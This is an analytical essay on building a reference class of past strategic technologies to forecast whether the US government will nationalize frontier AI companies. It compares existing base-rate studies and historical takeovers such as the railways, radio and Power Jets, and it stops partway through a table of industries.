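# Building a reference class of strategic technologies to forecast the nationalization of AI

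## What is a reference class, and why use one to forecast the nationalization of AI?

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the case a forecaster wants to predict and whose outcomes are known. Its base rate is the share of those cases that had the outcome of interest, so if k of n cases had it, the base rate is k/n. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin 2010) gives an example from traffic. A surveillance video shows eighteen of twenty cars at a junction going through a red light. Someone who knows only that a defendant's car was one of the twenty would put the chance that it ran the light at 18/20, or 90%.

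Forecasters have begun to use the same arithmetic to estimate how likely a government is to take over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They count how many past technologies, such as the atomic bomb and the computer, came under some form of government control. Dividing that count by the total number of technologies is as easy as it was with the cars. Deciding which technologies to include and which of them were government-controlled is harder, because people can more easily disagree about what counts as a strategic technology or government control than about what counts as a car or running a red light.

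### Forecasting from the class and forecasting from the case

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how a failure of his own led him to this subject. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked the members to write down privately how long they needed to finish a draft. Their estimates clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that the ones he could recall finishing had taken seven to ten years. Yet a few minutes earlier, Fox's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later, and the textbook was never used.

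Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the two kinds of forecast that Fox had made the inside view and the outside view. A person who takes the inside view forecasts from the details of the case, meaning its plan, its progress so far, and the obstacles in sight. A person who takes the outside view ignores those details and forecasts from what happened in a class of similar cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo attributed overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view, and observed that decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases.

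Kahneman claims only that the outside view, with a properly chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies. He thinks the accuracy of Fox's second forecast was a fluke and does not offer it as evidence. The class gives what he calls a baseline prediction, the one you would make about a case if you knew only its category. Further information then moves the forecast up or down. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York would start from the average for women in the city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team.

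Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turned the outside view into reference class forecasting, a procedure for planners of large construction projects. The planner first identifies a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class. Finally, the planner places the new project within the distribution, which in practice means moving the first guess toward the class average and widening the range around it. Planners appeared to need this procedure, because cost forecasts for rail projects had been wrong by 44.7% on average and seventy years of data showed no improvement. The errors were also mostly in one direction, whereas bad data alone would have scattered them around zero.

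Some experimental evidence also supports using a reference class. Flyvbjerg reports a study of new college students who, on average, expected to do better than 84% of their peers. When the researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, which the students already knew, the average expected rating was 20% lower.

How much of this carries over to AI is less clear than forecasters sometimes assume. The evidence mostly concerns people who predict their own success, and who have reasons to hope for it and occasionally to lie about it. Someone who forecasts what the US government will do to an AI company is usually not planning the action, and it is hard to say in which direction the inside view would mislead them. The neglect of past frequencies does seem to carry over. Adding details to a story about a government seizing an AI laboratory can make it more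 convincing, although each detail makes the whole story less probable. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies and that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and both problems may well apply to AI.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and those classes usually have different base rates. The logician John Venn observed in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that a single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who coined the phrase "reference class problem", advised using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This advice only partly helps, because a class can be narrowed in many directions. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects not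 only definitions of probability as a frequency but also, in different forms, versions of the rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief.

Franklin repeats an old textbook puzzle that shows how widely estimates from two reference classes can differ. Suppose that 99% of Texans are millionaires, that 1% of philosophers are, and that nobody has figures on Texan philosophers. The puzzle is whether Jones, who is both a Texan and a philosopher, is a millionaire.

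Like Jones, AI belongs to several classes at once. It has very many uses, some of them military, and building it takes construction on an enormous scale. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (the IAPS study), sorted 35 American innovations into five classes of this kind. The share of projects that the US government had led ranged from 23% in one class to 78% in another, so the choice of class largely determines the forecast.

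Franklin's own proposal came out of a debate about evidence in court. The law professor Edward Cheng (2009) had discussed the case of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian who smuggled heroin through New York's John F. Kennedy Airport. His sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, when he wasn't caught. The estimate was based on the average amount that officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at that airport in the same period. But Shonubi also worked as a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, which raises the question of why the estimate should use the average for Nigerian smugglers rather than the average for toll collectors.

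According to Franklin, a feature belongs in the definition of a reference class only if it is correlated with the outcome. The number of bathrooms helps define the class of "similar" houses because houses with more bathrooms tend to have higher prices, while the street number is left out because it is not correlated with price. A feature can also be left out if other features already supply the same information. The ideal class contains the cases that share all the relevant features with the case in question.

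Strategic technologies are those whose effects on national power give a state a reason to step in that firms' own incentives do not supply. Resemblance to AI is not enough to include one in the reference class, because the features that define the class must have made a difference to what governments did. Military usefulness belongs in the definition if governments have taken control of militarily useful technologies more often than of others. The same test applies to whether a technology involved computers or whether journalists like to compare it with AI.

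But this condition quickly leaves too few cases to compare. Three yes-or-no features split 35 innovations into eight groups of four or five cases each, if the split is even, and a fourth feature halves the groups again. Franklin advises using wider classes when the ideal one is too small. If the wider classes give different estimates, as they do for Jones, he says that how to combine them is an unsolved problem, and that people may end up arguing over which feature matters more.

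This is also circular, because measuring a correlation takes many cases, and the original problem was a shortage of cases. In practice, then, anyone building a class of technologies has to rely largely on prior beliefs about what influences governments. Franklin allows this, but wants a committee of experts or something like cross-examination to test those beliefs. Better statistics would not remove the need for judgment. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) defends statistical tools for predicting many individual probabilities at once, but grants that they cannot solve the problem for an individual case, such as whether the United States nationalizes its AI companies. A forecaster can probably hope for no more than a handful of defensible classes, with reasons for trusting some more than others.

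### What nationalization means, and why people forecast it for AI

To nationalize something ordinarily means to bring private assets under state ownership. The essay *Soft Nationalization* gives this as the traditional meaning, then argues that government control of AI will take other forms. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) likewise treats the formal seizure of a company as the most extreme in a range of controls. On that account, the more precise question is who has custody of the most advanced systems, who may use them and who decides on their release.

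Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build models that could matter for cyber operations, intelligence and military planning, and a government might conclude that such models are too important to leave in private hands. The US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, over the military use of its models, brought the question of nationalization to a wider public. Some researchers had already expected closer state involvement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a US national project to race for advanced AI as one of four scenarios for the coming years, and doubt that governments will stay uninvolved once AI becomes strategically important.

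Predictions differ widely, though they concern somewhat different events. The IAPS study cites former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The study also cites the forecasting platform Metaculus, where forecasters in 2025 put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" at 13%. Researchers have to decide whether to work on making a state project safe or a private one, and either choice depends on an implicit guess about which will exist. Anderson-Samways and Delaney add that confident talk of an imminent American project could lead other countries to start their own, helping to cause the predicted race.

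Most of the argument so far has come from the inside view. For example, *Soft Nationalization* concludes that a consolidated government takeover is unlikely because frontier AI, with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, is unlike any industry that a state has nationalized before. That may be correct, but Franklin's condition suggests checking whether the size of an industry, or the number of people in it, actually held governments back in earlier cases. If it did, size belongs in the definition of the class, and the forecast should come down. Otherwise, AI's unusual size is no reason to change the forecast.

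### A question that can be scored

The question "Will AI be nationalized?" is too vague to answer from history or any other evidence. Two people could watch the same events for ten years and still disagree about whether it had happened. A usable question specifies an actor, an event and a deadline.

It is easy to specify some of these and leave the rest vague. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) names the companies and the date, and splits the event into "soft nationalization" and "hard nationalization". From those labels alone, a reader can't tell whether, for instance, a government that buys a tenth of a company's shares has softly nationalized it.

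The IAPS study uses a much stricter definition. It forecasts whether the US government will both control the development of a certain AI system, including whether and when it starts and stops, and acquire the finished model, so that it can deploy the model as it sees fit. The system is the first to make leading research teams on AI algorithms ten times as fast, and the forecast assumes that such a system first appears in the United States by 2035. A president's power to halt a company's training run would not count if the government never acquired the model, nor would a law that obliged the company to hand over a copy if officials had no say over the training. The definition also excludes a government that seized the finished system from its private developer, though it includes one that commissioned the system from the start, which is a little odd for anyone interested in nationalization.

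A question about nationalization itself could read as follows. *Will the federal government of the United States, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2035, acquire a majority of the voting shares of OpenAI or Anthropic, or else the legal power both to start and stop that company's training runs and to decide how it deploys its models?*

The answer would still be no if the Chinese government or the state of California carried out the takeover. It would also be no if a licensing law let officials block the release of a model, because the company would still choose when to train. Some readers will count a veto over releases as nationalization, and they could write a separate question that includes it. The question here needs to be clear enough that two people checking the public record in January 2036 would give the same answer.

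Because the forecast covers nine years, the base rate should be measured over periods of about that length. Counting the technologies that some state took over at any point in a century would overstate the odds.

Whoever builds the class therefore has to make the same choices for every past technology. They must decide which event to count and which technologies to include. They need outcome codes and a rule for what evidence places a technology under each code. They must pick the date at which to record the outcome, because a government can take over a technology and later give it up. They also have to decide how many cases they have, since the atomic bomb and the nuclear reactor might be two cases or one.

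## What rates have the existing studies found?

Two studies have counted how often the US government controlled important new technologies. An exploratory count from 2024 put the rate at 28%. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the IAPS study, gives five rates, from 23% to 78%. Both studies started from much the same material, so their results probably differ more because of the researchers' choices than because of the history itself.

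### The count that gave 28%

Bill Anderson-Samways, who later co-wrote the IAPS study, compiled the cases for the 2024 count in 2023 but did not publish them. He looked for three kinds of technology that might resemble advanced AI. General-purpose technologies improve for a long time, spread widely, and have many uses and spillovers. Ambitious technologies are those that a serious field of science or engineering had explicitly tried to build. Dual-use technologies have both beneficial and harmful uses. The cases span 1886 to 2023, starting with the automobile.

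Anderson-Samways had also recorded control by allied governments, but the 2024 count covered only the US government, with some of the entries adjusted. Control meant, roughly, that the government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying a technology just before it first worked. A joint project with companies or other countries qualified if the US government had at least half the say, even if it did not own all the intellectual property. Regulation of the kind AI companies now face did not qualify.

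A technology scores 1 if it is under US government control and 0 otherwise. The laser (1960) and the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010) score 0, but the first synthetic virus (poliovirus, 2002) scores 1.

The computer, dated to 1943, scores 0.33 because several groups developed it under different arrangements. The fraction seems to be something like a share of the credit for the invention. If three teams had equal claims to the first computer, for example, and the US government controlled one of them, the score would be 0.33. The fraction is not the share of decisions that American officials made, because any share below half would have scored 0.

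The scores add up to 7.7. The list contains 27.5 cases, which implies that at least one entry counts as less than a whole case. Dividing 7.7 by 27.5 gives 28%.

Of the 7.7 innovations, government employees completed 6.04 and contractors completed 1.67, or about 22%. These figures depend on who counts as an employee. The author counted the Manhattan Project scientists who built the atomic bomb as government employees because they worked mainly for the government at the time. The author counted the engineers who built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, at the University of Pennsylvania as academics, although they worked under a military contract. The author made these judgments quickly, so the figures aren't reliable to two decimal places.

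The list omits some obvious technologies, including CRISPR gene editing and the F-35 fighter. The author offered the 28% figure as a rough input for other researchers and noted that the rate was higher in wartime and for expensive projects.

### Five rates for 35 innovations

Anderson-Samways and Delaney kept the three kinds of technology and added two more classes: very expensive projects and past AI systems. They took the cases in each class from a list someone else had compiled. The advantage is that the people who made those lists had other purposes and were not trying to make state control look common or rare.

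The general-purpose technologies come from a 2005 book on economic growth by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. The ambitious technologies come from Davidson (2021), who estimated when advanced AI would arrive. For dual-use technologies, Anderson-Samways and Delaney used a review of Canadian research policy by Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith (2014). They took megaprojects from a database of infrastructure costs by Potter (2024) and kept only those that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in the years they took place. The AI systems come from a database of notable models by the research organization Epoch AI (2025). Anderson-Samways and Delaney kept the American models that had more than 1,000 citations and that Epoch considered historically significant.

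| Class | Source list | State-led share | Smallest count that gives this share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Ambitious STEM technologies | Davidson | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| Dual-use technologies | Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith | 57% | 4 of 7 |
| Megaprojects | Potter | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Past AI developments | Epoch AI | 23% | 3 of 13 |

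The report gives the shares but not the number of cases in each class, so the numbers in the last column are inferred. They are the smallest whole numbers that round to each percentage, and the true numbers could be larger. Even these minimums add up to 42 cases, but the study covers only 35 innovations. Several innovations must therefore belong to more than one class, unless some have fractional scores.

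Anderson-Samways and Delaney had reasons to expect most of these differences. General-purpose technologies can be very profitable, so companies often build them without government help. Ambitious technologies have uncertain payoffs, which some economic theories say deter companies more than governments. Governments can also afford megaprojects that no single company could pay for. Companies have built most of the important AI systems so far and may continue to. Anderson-Samways and Delaney thought the effect could go either way only for dual-use technologies. The rates fall roughly in the order these reasons suggest, but this is weak support because the classes are small and the reasons were published together with the results.

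The filters probably affect the rates as well. Few organizations other than governments can spend 0.1% of GDP on one project, so a class defined by cost will tend to contain government projects. The citation filter for AI models has the opposite effect, because researchers can't cite a system that an intelligence agency has kept secret.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also built a statistical tool that combines the classes, and it gives 59% when all five have equal weight.

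The two new classes don't explain why these rates are so much higher than 28%, because the three classes that also appear in the 2024 count average 53% on their own. The difference must come from how the researchers defined control, how they scored particular cases, or which cases they left out.

### Two definitions of control

The 2024 count requires the US government to make at least half of the important decisions, while the IAPS study requires the government both to control when development starts and stops and to acquire the finished product.

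The two tests can give different answers for a defense contract. The Air Force might order a new aircraft from a company, keep the power to cancel the order, and take delivery at the end, while the company's engineers make nearly all the design decisions. The project is state-led under the IAPS definition, which doesn't require the government to take part in daily decisions and even allows the contractor to keep a copy of what it builds. Under the 2024 definition, the answer depends on how much weight the power to cancel gets relative to thousands of engineering decisions. Many people would probably say the company had more than half of the control.

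The tests can also disagree in the other direction. A government might hold most of the board seats in a joint company, and so make most of the decisions, without any right to use the product. It would have control under the 2024 definition but not under the IAPS one.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney call their definition stringent, which is fair for AI today. But older technologies may meet it more easily, because an ordinary government purchase of something new can satisfy both conditions. This may explain some of the difference between 28% and 53%, but it is hard to say how much because neither study scored its cases under both definitions.

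The studies also describe the form of control differently. Anderson-Samways and Delaney mention the Manhattan Project as an example of a consortium, in which the government coordinates two or more laboratories. The 2024 count classifies it as work by the government's own employees. The bomb counts as government-controlled on either description, so the overall rate stays the same. But the two studies offer different lessons about whether the government would build AI itself or bring companies together.

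### Foreign inventions in the denominator

The automobile scores 0 in the 2024 count and lowers the rate, even though Karl Benz patented his in Germany in 1886 and the US government had practically no opportunity to control it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed the automobile, along with every other invention that was not purely American.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a list contains 20 inventions, 10 American and 10 foreign, and that the US government controlled 5 of the American ones and none of the others. Its rate of control over American inventions is 5/10, or 50%. Over the whole list it is 5/20, or 25%. The government treated American inventors in exactly the same way in both calculations. In general, if the US government controls no foreign inventions,

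rate over all inventions = American share of inventions × rate among American inventions.

The IAPS study's footnotes list the cases its authors removed, so those cases can be added back. Apart from everything before the Industrial Revolution, they removed nine general-purpose technologies: the steam engine, the factory system, electricity, the steamship, the railway, the internal combustion engine, the automobile, lean production and nanotechnology. They also removed seven ambitious technologies: the steam engine again, the periodic table, the structure of DNA, DNA sequencing, CRISPR, antibiotics and the Standard Model of particle physics. Finally, they removed seven dual-use cases: chlorine gas, sulfur mustard, an enhanced mousepox virus, the Human Genome Project, rational protein design, research on which hosts H5N1 flu can infect, and nanotechnology again.

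With the minimum counts from the table, the three shared classes have 11 state-led cases out of 20, or 55%. Adding the 23 removed entries and scoring them all as 0 gives 11 out of 43, or 26%. The list for the 2024 count starts in the 1880s, so a fairer comparison leaves out the entries that are clearly older: the steam engine (twice), the factory system, the steamship, the railway and the periodic table. That gives 11 out of 37, or 30%.

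The 2024 count's figure of 28% lies between these two results, a closer match than we should expect from such a rough calculation. Some technologies appear twice, and the lists differ (the 2024 count did not include CRISPR, for instance). If the true number of American cases were twice the minimum, the last figure would be 39%. Still, foreign inventions could explain most of the gap between the studies, and perhaps nearly all of it.

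Whether to include them depends on the forecast. The 2024 count was meant to help forecast whether the US government would control the first AGI, which might come from any country. Anderson-Samways and Delaney assumed that the system would be American. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a forecast of whether the United States will nationalize them should leave out inventions that the US government never had a chance to control. For this purpose, 28% is probably too low.

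Even for the first AGI anywhere in the world, it would be better to estimate the chance that it is American separately from the chance that the US government controls it if it is. The 2024 count combines the two, so using it means assuming that the United States will account for the same share of advanced AI as it did of important inventions since 1886. Someone who accepted the 55% rate and thought there was an 80% chance that the first AGI would be American would estimate a 44% chance (0.8 × 0.55) that the US government will control it.

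Removing foreign cases loses some information. The German army used chlorine gas as a weapon in 1915, which is clearly relevant to whether states take charge of dangerous technologies. Scoring the case 0 for US control hides this, and so does leaving it out. A researcher could instead score each technology by whether the government of the country that developed it controlled it. Chlorine gas would then probably score 1. The resulting rate would describe governments in general, so a forecaster would have to decide how much the United States resembles the others.

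International projects are harder to classify. The US government started the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it, but the 2024 count lists the decoding of the genome as 0, and one reader objected to that score. Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed the project because it was not solely American. With the minimum counts, keeping it and scoring it as 1 would raise the dual-use rate from 4 out of 7 (57%) to 5 out of 8 (63%).

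### Comparing technologies without counting them

Most writing on historical precedents for AI does not produce a rate. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organization RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four partly because they differed from one another, but mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. For example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

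The four had different outcomes. Some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. President Kennedy later feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever acquired them, and one, South Africa, gave them up. The internet began with military research money, and the US government was an important early customer. The government left most technical decisions to researchers, and in 1995 it handed the main network to private companies.

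The US government lost control of encryption against its will. Until the 1970s, the government was practically the only user. Then academics with government grants invented public key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency tried and failed to stop the funding. For about two decades, export rules treated strong encryption as a munition. American software companies lost sales abroad, while determined foreign users obtained encryption anyway. The government largely abandoned the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996.

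Scientists voluntarily paused certain genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. Later rules were less successful. A Chinese scientist announced in 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, and he went to prison for it.

These four cases can't give a useful base rate, because Vermeer chose them for their place in current debates and there is no reason to think that they represent strategic technologies in general. The US government arguably controlled three of the technologies at the start (all but genetic engineering) and still controls only nuclear weapons, which would give a rate of 75% for initial control and 25% for current control.

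Vermeer's comparison offers an explanation of why control lasted in some cases and failed in others, which coding each case as 0 or 1 would leave out. He argues that governments can control physical things much more easily than knowledge. Officials can monitor and restrict nuclear material, but anyone who understands an encryption method can copy it. He also thinks the encryption rules worked for a while because academics accepted that the security concern was real, and broke down after companies and researchers felt excluded from the decisions.

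The internet also shows how much a single score can leave out. Anderson-Samways and Delaney mention ARPANET, the military research network that grew into the internet, as an example of a government-led consortium. Vermeer describes a government that paid for the research but mostly stayed out of decisions about how to develop the technology. Both accounts can be true, because a government can have the power to start and stop a project and still leave the design to others. On Vermeer's account, however, the internet might well score 0 under the 2024 definition, which requires the government to make at least half of the decisions.

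The essay *Soft Nationalization* also avoids probabilities. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe its analysis as "deliberately non-probabilistic" and based on its authors' intuitions. Anderson-Samways and Delaney prefer numbers because different people take the same word, such as "plausible" or "unlikely", to mean very different probabilities. That is a good reason to state a forecast as a number, but a historical count isn't necessarily the best source for it. If Congress were considering a bill to take over OpenAI, a lawyer's reading of the bill would be more useful than the 2024 count, which doesn't indicate which powers a president would use or whether the courts would allow it.

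Vermeer's account suggests that physical assets make control easier, but neither the 2024 count nor the IAPS study reports separate rates for technologies with and without them. A researcher could record which of the 35 American innovations required materials or equipment that officials could track, then compare the state-led share of each group. If governments had led a much larger share of the projects that required such materials or equipment, AI's dependence on advanced chips would be a reason to raise the forecast.

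## Is the event a state building a technology or a state taking it over?

The atomic bomb raises the rate of state control in both studies, but it is a case of state-led development, in which a government starts, directs and acquires a technology from the outset. No company was building a bomb in 1942, so the US government had no existing project to take over. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026), a newsletter summary, describes the Manhattan Project as a new government program and contrasts it with the takeover of an existing company. Nationalizing OpenAI would be a state takeover, in which a government gains ownership of, or deciding power over, a technology that private actors are already developing or running.

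The existing counts mostly measure state-led development. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI* (2024) and the IAPS study both score a technology by who controlled its original development. Under either method, a technology that a government seized ten years after its invention would score 0.

The airplane scores 0 in the 2024 count because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation when they built theirs, but the US government later took over companies that made airplanes. In June 1941, during a strike, President Roosevelt authorized the Secretary of War to take over a plant of North American Aviation, a Californian company that made military aircraft. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* also lists Brewster Aeronautical, which the Navy took over in 1942. Only these takeovers, and not who invented the airplane, are evidence about nationalization.

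### Cases at risk

A divorce rate is more useful if it leaves out people who aren't married. In the same way, a takeover rate should leave out technologies that had no private owner to displace. A case is at risk if there was a private developer or operator that the state could have taken over, and

takeover rate = number of takeovers ÷ number of cases at risk.

Suppose a government built four of ten technologies itself. Private companies built the other six, and the government later took over two of them. The earlier studies would report a rate of 4/10, or 40%. The takeover rate is 2/6, or 33%. Dividing the two takeovers by all ten technologies would give 20%, which is too low for a forecast about companies that already exist.

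Contractors are harder to classify. A company that builds something under a government contract is still at risk of a change of ownership, because its shareholders own it and the government could buy it. But the company may have already given up the power to decide when the project stops, so a purchase might transfer little control. In *Will the US Government Control the First AGI*, government employees completed 6.04 of the 27.5 technologies, so at most about 21.5 were at risk. The true number must be lower, because the 21.5 include foreign inventions and university discoveries.

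Some of the foreign inventions belong in the denominator after all. The automobile came from Germany, but American companies went on to make millions of cars, and the US government could have taken over those companies. The railway also came from abroad, and the government could have taken over the American companies that ran railways.

### Why the IAPS data contain no nationalizations

One participant in the IAPS workshop doubted that the US government would nationalize an AI company, partly because "nationalization was absent in the reference class data". The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the 35 innovations could have been nationalized.

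The smallest counts that fit the published percentages are 21 state-led and 21 private entries, and seven of these 42 entries are repeats. As a rough estimate, the government left private developers in charge of between 14 different innovations (if all the repeats are private) and 21 (if all are state-led). Some of the contractor projects could also have been taken over. Finding no takeovers in about 14 to 21 cases is some evidence that takeovers are uncommon.

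However, hardly any government takeover could have counted as nationalization under this coding. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* defines nationalization as the transfer of a project from a single private laboratory to a single government laboratory, which then completes it. If the government seized a company before the final project began, the project would count as the work of a government laboratory. If it seized two companies and merged them, the project would count as a consortium. If it seized the finished product, the case wouldn't count as state-led. The American takeovers of railroads, telephones, radio stations and aircraft factories all happened after the technology was working, so none of them would qualify.

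On average, the workshop's participants gave a 4% chance that the government would nationalize a company midway through building the AI system in question. Two of them thought that the government was more likely to step in after a training run, when officials could see impressive results. Because the 4% covers only nationalization midway through development, the chance that the United States will nationalize an AI company at some point could be considerably higher.

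### Telephones, radio and jet engines

At the end of July 1918, the US Post Office took control of the country's telephone and telegraph networks, including those of AT&T and Western Union. A congressional resolution allowed President Wilson to do this for national security, and he used it six days after signing it. Although the companies kept their property, this was a takeover because the government made them sign contracts that gave it control of their operations and revenue.

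The government gave the networks back after about a year. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, attribute the return partly to the limits of war as a justification for extraordinary measures. They also think the return shows how hard it is for governments to oversee an industry that needs large investments while its technology is changing quickly. That description fits AI well, but it is a better reason to expect a short takeover than to expect none, since officials in 1918 may not have known how difficult the job would be.

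The telephone also shows how much the choice of country matters. According to Janson and Yoo, governments owned the telephone system in every major country except the United States. Britain's Post Office took over the inland telegraph in 1870 and bought the last large private telephone network in 1912, both in peacetime (Broadband Breakfast, *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*). A worldwide count would therefore include lasting takeovers of the telephone as well as the brief American one. It would have to exclude any country where the government built the network itself, because there was no private company to take over.

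Radio was much newer than the telephone when the US Navy took it over in April 1917. The first broadcast was in 1906, and the first radio factory opened in 1912. Hanna describes how the Navy took over about 50 commercial stations, closed all the others and overrode patents. In 1918 it bought stations and patents from two large companies, Federal Telegraph and American Marconi. After the war, Congress rejected bills to make the Navy's control permanent. But the Navy refused to return the industry to its previous owners, who had foreign connections, and handed it to a new American company, RCA.

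Radio is probably the American case most like AI. It was a young technology with obvious military uses, and private companies were developing it. But the country had just entered a world war, and a 1912 law already allowed the president to take over radio in wartime.

The British government's purchase of Power Jets is a more recent case. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, formed the company in 1936 to develop the jet engine. In October 1943 Sir Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, told Whittle that he intended to nationalize Power Jets and no other company. According to *Power Jets a brief resumé*, a timeline on a website about Whittle, the company reluctantly accepted £135,000 after the ministry refused to go to arbitration. The ministry merged Power Jets with the government's own gas turbine section in 1944, and the combined organization became a state research establishment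 in 1946, according to the National Archives' *Records of the National Gas Turbine Establishment and predecessors*.

A member of Parliament called the purchase an expropriation. Cripps replied that the directors had negotiated the terms and the shareholders would vote on them (Hansard, 26 April 1944). The case counts as a takeover whether or not the sale was voluntary, because ownership passed to the state.

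It is less clear what the state took over. Cripps had told Parliament that the country needed a permanent government research center for gas turbines (Hansard, 1944). The next day he added that several private firms were already developing jet engines under government contract and would receive the center's results (Hansard, 20 April 1944). This suggests that he did not plan to run the whole industry. Power Jets itself no longer competed in making engines, according to Cranfield University's *World War II*.

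If each company is a case, Power Jets counts as one takeover, and the other jet engine firms count as companies the government could have taken over but didn't. If there were five firms in all, the rate would be 1/5, or 20%. If each technology is a case, the jet engine scores 1 if taking over a single company is enough and 0 if the government has to control the whole industry. The United States could nationalize OpenAI or Anthropic by taking over one company, but nationalizing AI would require much more, and Power Jets would be a poor precedent for that.

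### What lists of takeovers can show

Hanna's history avoids the problem with the two earlier counts because it lists takeovers, meaning cases in which ownership or control of private assets clearly passed to the federal government. He wrote it to support a public takeover of fossil fuel companies, and he calls it illustrative, so it isn't a complete record.

His table for the Second World War has 64 entries, ranging from single factories to 565 railroads and 3,300 coal mines. One of them, the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, already belonged to the city rather than to a private company. In the three months before Japan's surrender, the government took over about one plant a week.

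Hanna's table doesn't show how many companies the government could have seized but didn't, so we can't tell whether this rate is as high as it sounds. The denominator could be all companies with war contracts, or all companies with a labor dispute serious enough to reach the National War Labor Board, which settled such disputes. The second would give a much higher rate, because strikes led to many of the seizures.

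Most of these seizures have little in common with a takeover of an AI company. When the government seized the railroads in December 1943 to prevent a strike, it made the railroad presidents colonels, left them in charge of the regions, and returned the railroads 19 days later. In Philadelphia, the War Department took over the transit company for two weeks after white workers went on strike because black workers were about to become operators. In both cases, the government wanted to keep trains and buses running. A government that took over OpenAI would probably want to change what the company built or who could use it.

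A few entries in the table are technology companies, such as North American Aviation and AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. But the government also seized textile mills, leather factories and a chain of department stores. Advanced technology evidently wasn't a condition for seizure, and we can't tell whether it made seizure more likely without knowing how many companies of each kind there were.

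Companies that refused the government's terms may be a better comparison. In the First World War, the government seized the gun maker Smith & Wesson, which was fighting the labor board over workers it had fired for joining a union. It also seized Liberty Ordnance and Mosler Safe, which wouldn't or couldn't supply war materials at a reasonable price. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War was similar, since a supplier and its military customer disagreed about terms. The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to TBPN Digest, but did not seize it. In a list of such disputes, Anthropic would count as a company at risk of takeover that has not been taken over so far.

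The government also took control of 17 subsidiaries of German and Japanese companies during the Second World War. Some were technologically advanced, such as the drug company Schering and the optics company Carl Zeiss, and the government kept them for a median of seven years. But the group also included a champagne maker and a brewery. The government took over these companies because of who owned them, so the cases provide little evidence about whether it would take over American-owned AI companies.

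The law has changed as well. In 1943 Congress gave the government the power to take over any facility that could be useful for war production. When President Truman seized the steel mills during the Korean War without such a law, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three and he gave the mills back. Hanna notes that four of the six justices in the majority thought a president might sometimes be able to act alone. Still, the rate of seizures in the 1940s would overstate what a president could do today without Congress.

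Outside the United States, many of the best-known nationalizations involved oil, such as Mexico's in 1938 and Iran's in 1951. The rate of oil nationalization has a convenient denominator, the number of years in which each country had private oil producers. But a government that takes over an oil field keeps the field when the owner leaves, and can hire other engineers to run it. A government could also keep an AI company's data centers, but the researchers could quit. One participant in the IAPS workshop thought that a takeover might backfire if many employees resigned in protest. For this reason, and because most of these countries were taking over foreign firms, the rate for oil may be too high for AI companies.

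### A rebuilt fraction

A researcher can avoid Hanna's missing denominator by choosing the technologies first and looking for takeovers afterward. The table below does this on a very small scale. It includes the general-purpose technologies from the two earlier studies' lists that American companies clearly operated as an industry, wherever the technology was invented. It leaves out technologies like the factory system and the internal combustion engine, which span so many industries that there is no particular set of companies to take over.

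| Technology | Did the US government take over the whole industry? | Did it take over any company or its property? |
|---|---|---|
| Railway | Yes (1917) | Yes |
| Electricity | No | Yes (Tennessee, 1939) |
| Steamship | No | Yes (three ships, 1941) |
| Airplane | No | Yes (North American Aviation, 1941) |
| Automobile | No | No |
| Computer | No | No |
| Internet | No | No |

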